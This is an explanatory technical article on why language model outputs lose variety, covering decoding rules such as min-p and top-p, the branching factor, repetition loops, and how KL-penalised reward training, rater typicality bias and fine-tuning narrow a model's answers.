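*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p as a way to raise the temperature without getting nonsense. In one example, the model predicts the next word in a sentence that describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 34.4%. Top-p keeps many poor alternatives, so it raises this only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%).

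Nguyen and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B on benchmarks. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, min-p scored 35.2% and top-p 36.1% at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.5, min-p still scored 18.4%, but top-p scored only 0.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3 and top-p 0.5%. But GPQA questions have four options, so 24.6% is about what guessing would achieve. Min-p apparently kept the answers readable at that temperature but not correct. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that human raters preferred min-p for both quality and diversity.

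*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined this evidence and rejected its main conclusions. A third of the human scores, those for sampling without truncation, were missing from the original analysis. Nguyen and colleagues had also pooled all settings into one test, including one with top-p at 0.1, an extremely tight cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded that setting and compared min-p with the other methods in 12 separate tests. Min-p was significantly better in five before correction for multiple testing and in one after. The min-p team responded with a second human study, in which min-p led mainly at high temperatures, where it scored lower for quality and diversity than it did at more moderate settings.

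Schaeffer and colleagues then gave every sampling method the same amount of tuning on GSM8K. They tested nine models, each before and after post-training, at 31 temperatures, with six settings per truncation rule. Min-p's best scores were largely indistinguishable from those of the other methods. With a different prompt format, min-p scored highest on 2 of 12 models.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared methods at fixed temperatures because many users choose a temperature and leave it there. Min-p protects these users if they choose a very high temperature. But a user who can lower the temperature has little reason to switch to min-p, and the evidence that it gives a better combination of quality and variety is weak. Min-p also had only a modest effect on repetition in the Artificial Hivemind study.

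Disputes like this are hard to settle because the differences are small and depend on the settings. In *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2025) also warn that published gains from newer truncation rules depend heavily on the chosen parameters. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes 8 to 32 responses per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test with few questions.

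### Narrowing within a response

A model's next-token distribution also tends to narrow as a response gets longer, even if the decoding rule stays the same. Yang and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at an average step. They generated 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The prompts included exam questions, news headlines, story plots and strings of random tokens.

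The branching factor usually fell during a response. It was two to five times as high in base models as in post-trained ones. The gap was largest at the start, where the branching factor could be about 12 in a base model and 1.2 in a post-trained one. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

Yang and colleagues tested whether post-training also causes the decline in branching factor within a response. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's own text with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both base and post-trained models. It had also fallen after random prompts, which have no meaning for the model to follow. The researchers conclude that models that condition on their own text tend to narrow their options as a response gets longer, while post-training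 lowers the overall branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that this narrowing is separate from post-training than that it depends on the model's own text. The random tokens came from another source, but they were also nonsense. The experiment didn't include a coherent passage by a human writer, which might lower the branching factor just as much. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models a plan and then a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher after news of a problem, such as a cart blocking a warehouse robot's route, than after a message that all was going well, though the difference was small in heavily post-trained models. Surprising content can therefore widen the choice again, at least briefly.

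They also looked at which training stage lowered the branching factor on a story-writing task. The results varied:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% drop | 20.5% drop (DPO) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% drop | 25.6% drop (DPO) |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF models | 4.05 → 2.35 | 2.35 → 2.17 (DPO or PPO) |

The last row comes from a public set of models trained with one pipeline. In that pipeline, a version of DPO that repeatedly collected judgements of the model's latest responses preserved more of the branching. Fine-tuning caused the larger drop in two of the three cases, so these data don't establish a general ranking of the stages.

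Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model toward continuations that have few alternatives and that the base model can already produce. They had a 70-billion-parameter base Llama 3 model write responses, with a small post-trained model supplying a word wherever the base model had low confidence in its next word. The branching factor dropped after these insertions, most of which came early. This fits their hypothesis, but the small model supplied words exactly where the base model had the most options, which could account for part of the drop.

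A low branching factor also explains why decoding settings often matter less after post-training. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and mathematics questions, first with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p 0.9, then with plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% in the base 70-billion-parameter model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% in its post-trained version. The post-trained model had little probability outside its most likely tokens, so truncation had little to remove. The pattern was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter models, where accuracy fell by 31% of its original value before post-training and by 20% after it.

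Yang and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's responses after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they take as evidence that the model was locked into one line of reasoning. But if the opening and the new ending both come from ordinary sampling with the same settings, the combined response has the same distribution as an uninterrupted one. Average accuracy should not change, so something else in the set-up probably caused the drop.

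### Loops

Narrowing within a response can end in a loop. At a temperature of 0.5, a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters began an essay about art and then repeated the same sentence over and over. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, argue that such loops occur when the model's internal state rarely leaves a small region.

A point that moves around a plane illustrates the idea. At each step, the point is pulled left or right at random, with the odds biased by its average past position. A low temperature strengthens this bias. Below a critical temperature, a small early lean to one side reinforces itself until the point stays on that side. This is only an analogy, but text generation has the same kind of feedback, because every token becomes part of the input for the next.

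Du and Tanaka-Ishii treated a language model's full list of next-token log-probabilities at each step as its state. They calculated the share of pairs of states that lay within a distance ε of each other. If that share grows in proportion to ε^d, d is the correlation dimension, a measure of how many independent directions the states vary in. This dimension fell when the text began to loop, and it was lower at low temperatures.

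Falling entropy, which would eventually leave only one possible token, cannot be the whole cause of loops. Du and Tanaka-Ishii adjusted the temperature at every step to hold the next-token entropy constant, and loops still appeared when they held it below a critical level. Damping the most persistent patterns in the model's stored internal values made collapse less common, which supports their account.

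Loops are repetition inside one response, so a model that never loops can still give everyone the same answer.

### Good alternatives in the wrong place

Truncation relies on good tokens ranking above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, as part of a study of 14 models. They describe two ways a distribution can be badly calibrated. In a failure of order, some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. In a failure of shape, the valid tokens may all rank first, but a few of them hold nearly all the probability.

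To check the order in which a model ranks candidate tokens, researchers forced it to use each candidate in turn, completed each response greedily and scored the results with a language model. In a story that opened with "In", the token at rank 208 produced the broken word "Ineeded". The tokens "Darth" at rank 35,007 and "cartoons" at rank 42,273 both led to stories that scored 10 out of 10. A cutoff loose enough to include those two tokens would also include many that lead to bad responses, and larger models were only slightly better. The scores are approximate, since they matched human ratings about 81% of the time.

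They then built a filter that used these labels to keep only valid tokens. Applying it to just the first two tokens of a response gave a mean embedding distance of 0.40. The best settings that kept at least 80% of responses valid reached 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, which was no better than temperature alone. These averages had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the ordinary rules is uncertain. The filter isn't a practical decoding method because someone must first try out and judge every candidate, but it shows that the models gave some probability to good alternatives that the usual rules couldn't separate from bad ones.

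When Llama 3.1 8B is asked for a random US state, the failure is one of shape alone. The model ranks the valid tokens above all others, but ordinary cutoff rules fail because they cannot detect where the valid tokens end. Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a cutoff rule the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. With a suitable temperature, this was enough for the model to produce only real states, and to produce them evenly. The number was not enough when the task was to produce random numbers with a limit on their sum, because valid and invalid tokens were mixed together in the ranking.

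They also proved that failures of shape compound with each choice in a response. Their theorem assumes that valid tokens rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. It defines diversity as the effective number of valid responses divided by the number that exist. If a response contains m steps with a real choice, and temperature is the only control, diversity can be at most e^(−cm), where c depends on how many invalid responses the user tolerates. As that tolerance approaches zero, c approaches ln 2, so the maximum diversity halves with each choice, and ten choices would leave at most about 0.1%. Real distributions are less regular than the theorem assumes, and the exact tests covered only short sequences.

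Banayeeanzade and colleagues locate the bottleneck in the model's probabilities, but they do not explain how those probabilities became so uneven or how much pretraining and the stages of post-training each contribute.

### The limit of temperature

One problem with raising the temperature to flatten a distribution that is too sharp is that it also makes bad tokens more likely, and there are a huge number of them. Suppose the vocabulary in the "Time is a" example also contains 50,000 nonsense tokens with a probability of one in a billion each. Together they would come up at 0.005% of steps at a temperature of 1, about 3% at 1.5, and 44% at 2. This kind of sudden change would explain why text-davinci-002 went almost directly from its most common answers to nonsense.

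The other obstacle is the size of the gap between the good answers. Temperature divides the difference between two log-probabilities by T. Suppose the log-probabilities of two acceptable answers differ by 14 nats, a gap that researchers have measured in practice. The likelier answer is e^14, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the other. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 nats, and therefore a temperature of 14 / 0.847 = 16.5, but common interfaces allow at most 2. At that setting the gap is still 7 nats, and the second answer appears about once in 1,100 responses.

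Removing the cap would not help much. At a temperature of 16.5, the 50,000 nonsense tokens in the example would account for more than 99.9% of the draws. A truncation rule applied before the temperature could delete them, but top-p or min-p at any usual setting would also delete the second answer, because its probability is less than one in a million. Top-k with k = 2 would keep the right two tokens, but choosing that k would require knowing in advance that this step had two good answers and that both ranked at the top.

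## Why preference and reward training favour one answer

Decoding can only use the probabilities that training produces. Preference training and reinforcement learning shift those probabilities toward high-scoring responses, and developers rely on a penalty for moving away from the reference model to limit the loss of variety. The distribution that best satisfies the training objective shows how far the penalty can limit that loss, and for the usual penalty this distribution has an exact formula.

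### The distribution that training aims for

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref). Developers choose the positive number β, and a larger β increases the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

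To find the best π, divide by −β and combine the logarithms:

−J(π)/β = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. Call its actual sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises J. Papers usually leave out Z and write π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to".

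Reward training with a KL penalty therefore pushes the model towards a particular target distribution. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask whether that target is itself varied. If it isn't, better optimisation will only make the model narrower. DPO uses the same formula, with a reward implied by the ranked pairs.

### Small gaps in reward

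Z cancels when one compares two responses, so their odds under the target are

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Suppose two answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, and the first earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.05, the exponential is e² = 7.39. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, and the first answer ends with a probability of 0.92. Other values of β give very different results:

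| β | Probability of the first answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 1.00 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. With that value, the same reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, or more than 10^43. But β is high or low only relative to the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

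A learned reward model rarely gives two different poems the same score, even if readers like them equally. With β = 0.001, an accidental difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring poem by about 22,000. So even with perfect optimisation, a model can settle on one poem that is no better than the others.

The penalty also affects which answer becomes most likely. If the second answer in the example gets the extra 0.1 of reward, it becomes more likely than the first only when β is below 0.1 / ln 1.5 = 0.247. Above that value, the first answer's higher probability under the reference model outweighs the second's higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this kind of switch in a simulation with two good regions, one with a higher reward and the other with a higher probability under the reference model. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the more likely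 region in the trained distribution changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Reward training can therefore change a model's most likely answer as well as narrow the range of its answers.

### Raters who prefer likely text

If several answers earned exactly the same reward, the formula would leave their relative proportions unchanged. The paper *Verbalized Sampling* suggests that equally good answers might still earn different rewards because raters prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered often, and that easily read text seems truer and better to them.

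A base model's log-probability is a convenient measure of how typical a text is. The paper models the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of answers falls from 2.80 to 1.90.

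This is the same operation as setting the temperature to 1/3, except that it acts on whole responses instead of single tokens and becomes part of the model's weights. The most likely response stays the same, so typicality bias alone can explain why responses become less varied, but not why a different response becomes the most likely.

The researchers looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They paired responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses the difference in log-probability to predict which response in a pair was rated more helpful.

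The estimated α was 0.57 with the first model and 0.65 with the second, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference raised the odds of the more typical response by 42–47%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, they estimated α at 0.46 and 0.49.

These results show fairly clearly that raters favoured likelier text in this dataset, but it is harder to say whether they favoured it *because* it was likely. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organised or closer to what the user wanted, and a good base model may give the better-written one a higher probability. In that case, part of α reflects real quality. Length is another possible cause. Later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict, so longer responses may have a higher average log-probability, and raters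 may like them for their detail.

The size of the effect on training is even less certain, because the regression uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives a power of 6.7. But for responses of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.57/200 = 0.00285 on the total, which gives a power of only 1.03. That still triples the odds between two responses that differ by 0.2 nats per token, but it is far below a power of 3. The formula also assumes that the base and reference models are the same, whereas the reference model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning.

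A second test compared five smaller base models with the preferred responses in four datasets. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6–61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This test did not control for quality at all. Agreement was higher on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled (57.5–60.2%) than on summaries that people had compared (51.6–56.4%), so the cause of the pattern isn't specific to human psychology.

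If the bias is real, collecting more ratings will not remove it. Skobelev and colleagues note that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it, because the bias comes from the population of raters and not from estimation error.

### Rewards that only mark right and wrong

A program that checks mathematical answers gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0, however familiar its text is. Two correct answers therefore have a reward difference of zero, so the exponential is 1 and their odds relative to each other are the same under the target as under the reference model, whatever the value of β.

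Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.30, by a rare method with probability 0.02, and otherwise gets it wrong. If training removes all the wrong answers, the target probabilities of the two methods are 0.9375 and 0.0625. Both have risen, but the common method is still 15 times as likely as the rare one. A weaker penalty removes more of the wrong answers without changing that ratio.

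Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this target the filtered model, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer. Without a KL penalty, the objective does not favour the filtered model over other fully correct models. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets an average reward of 1, and so does a model that spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers. With the penalty, as its weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model, because that is the fully correct distribution closest to the base model.

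This result is reassuring in theory, since the filtered model keeps all the base model's variety among correct answers. It also doesn't require a tiny β. By Dymetman's formula, a model that starts 10% correct should reach 90% at β = 0.23, and one that starts at 50% should reach 90% at β = 0.45.

Dymetman doubts that real training reaches the filtered distribution, because a model may be unable to represent it, while a single memorised answer is easy to represent. He illustrated this with the 27 possible three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence counted as correct if its first and last tokens matched, as they do in nine of the 27. The trained model chose each token using only the one before it, so it had no access to the first token when choosing the last.

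The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats here, equivalent to about seven equally likely sequences. The trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout when β was 0.2, and on just one of them when β was 0.1. Narrowing from three sequences to one was not necessary for accuracy, because a model that copies the previous token is always correct and can still produce all three. Covering the filtered model more fully did reduce accuracy. The best approximation to it by one standard measure was correct only about 39% of the time.

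Large language models are far less limited than this model. But Dymetman also trained a version that could represent the filtered model exactly, and it still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution found with a larger β reduced the collapse considerably, so the path that training takes must matter too.

### How training separates equally good answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain what happens along that path. The average reward, or expected return, weights each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. A common answer therefore has more influence on the update than a rare one. For a model that chooses directly between outcomes i and j by a softmax, they show that

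d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where t is training time and the advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward.

In the example with two methods, the average reward starts at 0.32, so both methods have an advantage of 0.68. The common method's term is 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204, and the rare one's is 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.0136, so the gap between them widens even though their rewards are equal. If we treat all wrong answers as one outcome and follow the equation until they make up 1% of responses, the common method goes from 15 times as likely as the rare one to about 200 times as likely. The filtered model would have kept the ratio at 15.

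Collapse is not inevitable in training that includes a KL penalty, because the combined objective has a single optimum that preserves the original ratio. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call collapse inevitable as long as expected return is the objective and say that the penalty merely opposes it. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer then approaches zero. But with a small β, the penalty pulls the model back only weakly, and training can end long before it has undone the early drift. This would also fit the collapse in Dymetman's more capable toy model.

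One of their experiments distinguishes this drift from a failure to explore. On a grid, 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 led to outcome B, and both outcomes earned the same reward. They trained a model with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares their rewards. The model reached both outcomes early in training but later almost stopped reaching B.

Their remedy divides each reward by how often the outcome appears in the sampled group, which cancels the advantage of being common. With this change, the model kept both outcomes. They also trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some data. The share of valid answers that appeared in samples rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction and from 9.5% to 61% on Boolean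 programs.

The gains support the explanation, but a method that gives rare answers extra reward would probably increase variety whatever caused the loss. The method also needs a way to tell when two responses count as the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but hard for stories, and groups large enough to estimate how often each outcome occurs. With four samples per group, recovery on causal graphs was 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO.

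Reward training can favour one correct answer over others by chance, even after the model has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but the variety of its answers kept falling until it gave only one path per problem. Each update made the valid path the model had just sampled more likely to be sampled again, so a small early difference due to chance could grow. They also proved that, once invalid steps have a probability of zero, each update leaves the distribution on average no closer to an even spread over the valid steps.

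### Reversing the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric, so developers can replace the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), called the reverse KL, with the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Textbooks describe the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and the forward KL as "mass covering". When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both. Switching to the forward KL therefore looks like an obvious way to prevent narrowing.

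GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition doesn't carry over. It concerns the distance between an inflexible model and a fixed target. In reward training, the penalty measures the distance to the reference model, and reversing it changes the target itself. The new optimum is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so their odds are again the same as in the reference model. The rare correct method stays 15 times less likely than the common one.

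When rewards are unequal, the penalty's direction matters more than this result might suggest. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a reward gap of 0.1, the forward penalty at β = 0.05 gives the better answer a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.92 under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.001, the other answer appears in one response in 250 under the forward penalty, but in fewer than one in 10^43 under the reverse penalty. Both targets are narrow, but a user who asks repeatedly could still see the second answer under the forward penalty.

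Other researchers do blame the reverse KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of divergence is an important but neglected factor in the loss of variety under right-or-wrong rewards. According to Dymetman, they found that forward KL and a related alternative improved accuracy on a single attempt and over many attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the problem to the reverse KL.

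The disagreement is partly about what the forward KL is measured against. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target from a group of sampled responses and approximates the forward KL to that target. Dymetman similarly favours minimising the forward KL from the filtered model, which penalises a model for missing correct answers. Both proposals replace the objective, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues analyse the effect of keeping the objective and only reversing its KL penalty. Even that smaller change could help during training in a way that an analysis of the optimum alone would miss, because the forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for any response in the reference distribution approaches zero.

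### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the reward so that the target becomes even. They choose a threshold for good answers, and among the answers above it they pick an anchor z that the reference model finds likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the example with two methods and β = 0.05, the common method is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rare method receives 1 + 0.05 × ln 15 = 1.135. The exponential divides the extra 0.135 by β, giving ln 15, which multiplies the rare method's probability by the factor of 15 it lacked. This technique is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Unlike techniques that reward variety directly, it needs no measure of how different two responses are.

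In the first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to answer either 1 or 2, with equal rewards for both. Under ordinary training, in all but one run the model came to give a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, in many runs the model gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format.

For the ordinary runs, the formula predicts that 1 and 2 keep the base model's proportions. Complete collapse therefore narrows the answers more than the target does, unless the base model almost never answered 2. A run that settled on 2 would have gone against the target. The drift during training that Sinha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe could explain this.

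The second test was closer to ordinary use. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on real chatbot requests with a learned reward model, then scored it on separate creative prompts with a different reward model. RLOO in the table is another reinforcement learning algorithm, and they based their version of MARA on it.

| Training | Reward on test prompts | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
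|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with the forward KL had the highest reward and the most distinct answers, but most of the differences in distinct answers are small relative to the standard errors of about 0.25. Semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, fell under every method, including MARA. In a third test, on models that propose drug molecules, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but they were not more varied in broad structure.

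The method works well when the good answers are few and known, but the evidence is weaker for open-ended requests. This is expected because the target distribution spreads probability evenly over individual texts. A story can be worded in countless ways, so one plot can still get most of the probability if it has more acceptable wordings than the others.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

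*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It derives the optimum, which gives every action a nonzero probability as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic distribution or one confined to a few actions.

The observation is correct, but the conclusion holds only in a sense that doesn't matter to users. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the second answer in the earlier example has a probability of about 10^−44, so no one will see it, and a truncation rule such as top-p would remove it anyway. The nonzero probability also doesn't depend on the penalty, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Gemma-3-4b, for example, answers 17 with a probability of 0.9996 but still gives the other numbers some probability.

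A strong enough KL penalty protects variety. At β = 1, the probabilities of the two answers in the example hardly change. In the path-finding experiments, Wang and colleagues found that models trained with a KL penalty still produced many different valid paths, and that a stronger penalty preserved more of them. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the training problems, because it kept the model close to the reference model, including its mistakes.

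## Where variety is lost during training

In practice, supervised fine-tuning can remove more variety than any later stage, even though it has no reward to maximise. Its objective would not make the model narrower if its examples were as varied as the base model's own answers.

In an early controlled comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Compared with SFT alone, RLHF made the summaries less varied in wording and in meaning, but a measure of how often they implied or contradicted one another showed no difference. Variety also didn't differ meaningfully in models that follow general instructions, possibly because these measures suit short texts. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further, the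 opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts. The comparison left out the base model, so it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Three training lines from one base model

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues covers 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, including the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

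The researchers gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, including news summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing the final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance between responses, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

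| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

For stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective ideas in the base model to 2.6 in both finished lines. For GSM8K's school math problems, it fell from 2.1 to 1.3 in the Think line, so 16 solutions contained little more variety than one. The stories also got better, according to a language model judge that preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

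The RL-Zero models may have kept the base model's variety because training changed them so little, so their results may not show that reinforcement learning is nearly harmless to variety. On GSM8K they got 50–61% of problems right on a single attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. Training rewarded them for mathematics, code and following instructions, so it isn't surprising that their stories hardly changed.

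The version trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the one trained with code rewards kept 88%. This may be because fewer programs pass code tests than texts satisfy a format rule, but the explanation is tentative because there were only one or two models per reward type.

### Why the examples matter

The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces and answers written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues believe the Think line lost more variety because its examples came from only two models.

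If a student imitates k teachers perfectly and in equal shares, its answers are a mixture of theirs, with entropy at most the teachers' average entropy plus ln k. For example, if each of two teachers has an effective number of 1.3 answers to a question, the student has at most 2.6, and only if the teachers never give the same answer. If both teachers nearly always compare time to a river, the second adds almost nothing. A student can reproduce its SFT data faithfully and still give a much narrower range of answers than the base model.

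The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model, which complicates the comparison. That Think model had already lost 62% of its variety, and a second round of SFT on the broader data reduced the loss to 38%. On the median task, the second round recovered 40% of the variety the first had removed. SFT can therefore widen a model's answers as well as narrow them, depending on the training examples.

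That doesn't establish that the number of teachers matters, because the Instruct examples also left out the reasoning, included calls to software functions and covered different prompts. A direct test would keep the prompts and kind of answer the same and change only the number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues leave such tests to future work. All their results also come from one model family at one size.

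The averages hide some exceptions to the two-teacher explanation. After SFT, the Instruct model gave more varied answers than the Think model on 13 of the 15 tasks, but less varied answers on two sets of general instructions. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the final models in both lines kept only 22% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep fall on PRISM to the two teachers, but the Instruct line fell just as far.

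DPO removed more from the Instruct line mainly because there was more left to remove. On one set of news summaries, called XSum, the mean distance in the base model was 0.451:

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.092 |
| Instruct | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |

Both lines ended with nearly the same variety, but they lost most of it at different stages. So even if SFT causes most of the narrowing in one pipeline, it may not in another that produces an equally narrow model. DPO can even raise variety, as it did on GSM8K, where the Instruct model's score rose from 0.105 to 0.141 before reinforcement learning cut it to 0.078.

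### More varied words, fewer ideas

On the story task, the Think line's answers appeared to become far more varied in wording but narrower in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished model, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

These results are compatible because a model can vary its wording without varying its plots. For example, it can write 16 differently worded stories that are all about a lonely lighthouse keeper. Training on examples from fluent writers teaches a model many ways to phrase things, but it can also lead the model to use the same plot most of the time.

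Part of the increase may come from less repetition within each story. The measure pools all 16 responses and compares the number of distinct word sequences with the number expected by chance, so a response that repeats itself lowers the score. Base models often fall into loops at low temperatures, and this study used 0.6. If post-training mostly stopped the loops, the score would rise even if the differences *between* stories stayed the same. On GSM8K, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

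Responses with similar embeddings can also disagree. On PRISM, the finished Think model's responses were classified as contradicting each other slightly more often than implying each other. For the Instruct model, implication was more common than contradiction. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think model was expressing different positions on contested questions or was just inconsistent.

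### Answers without visible reasoning

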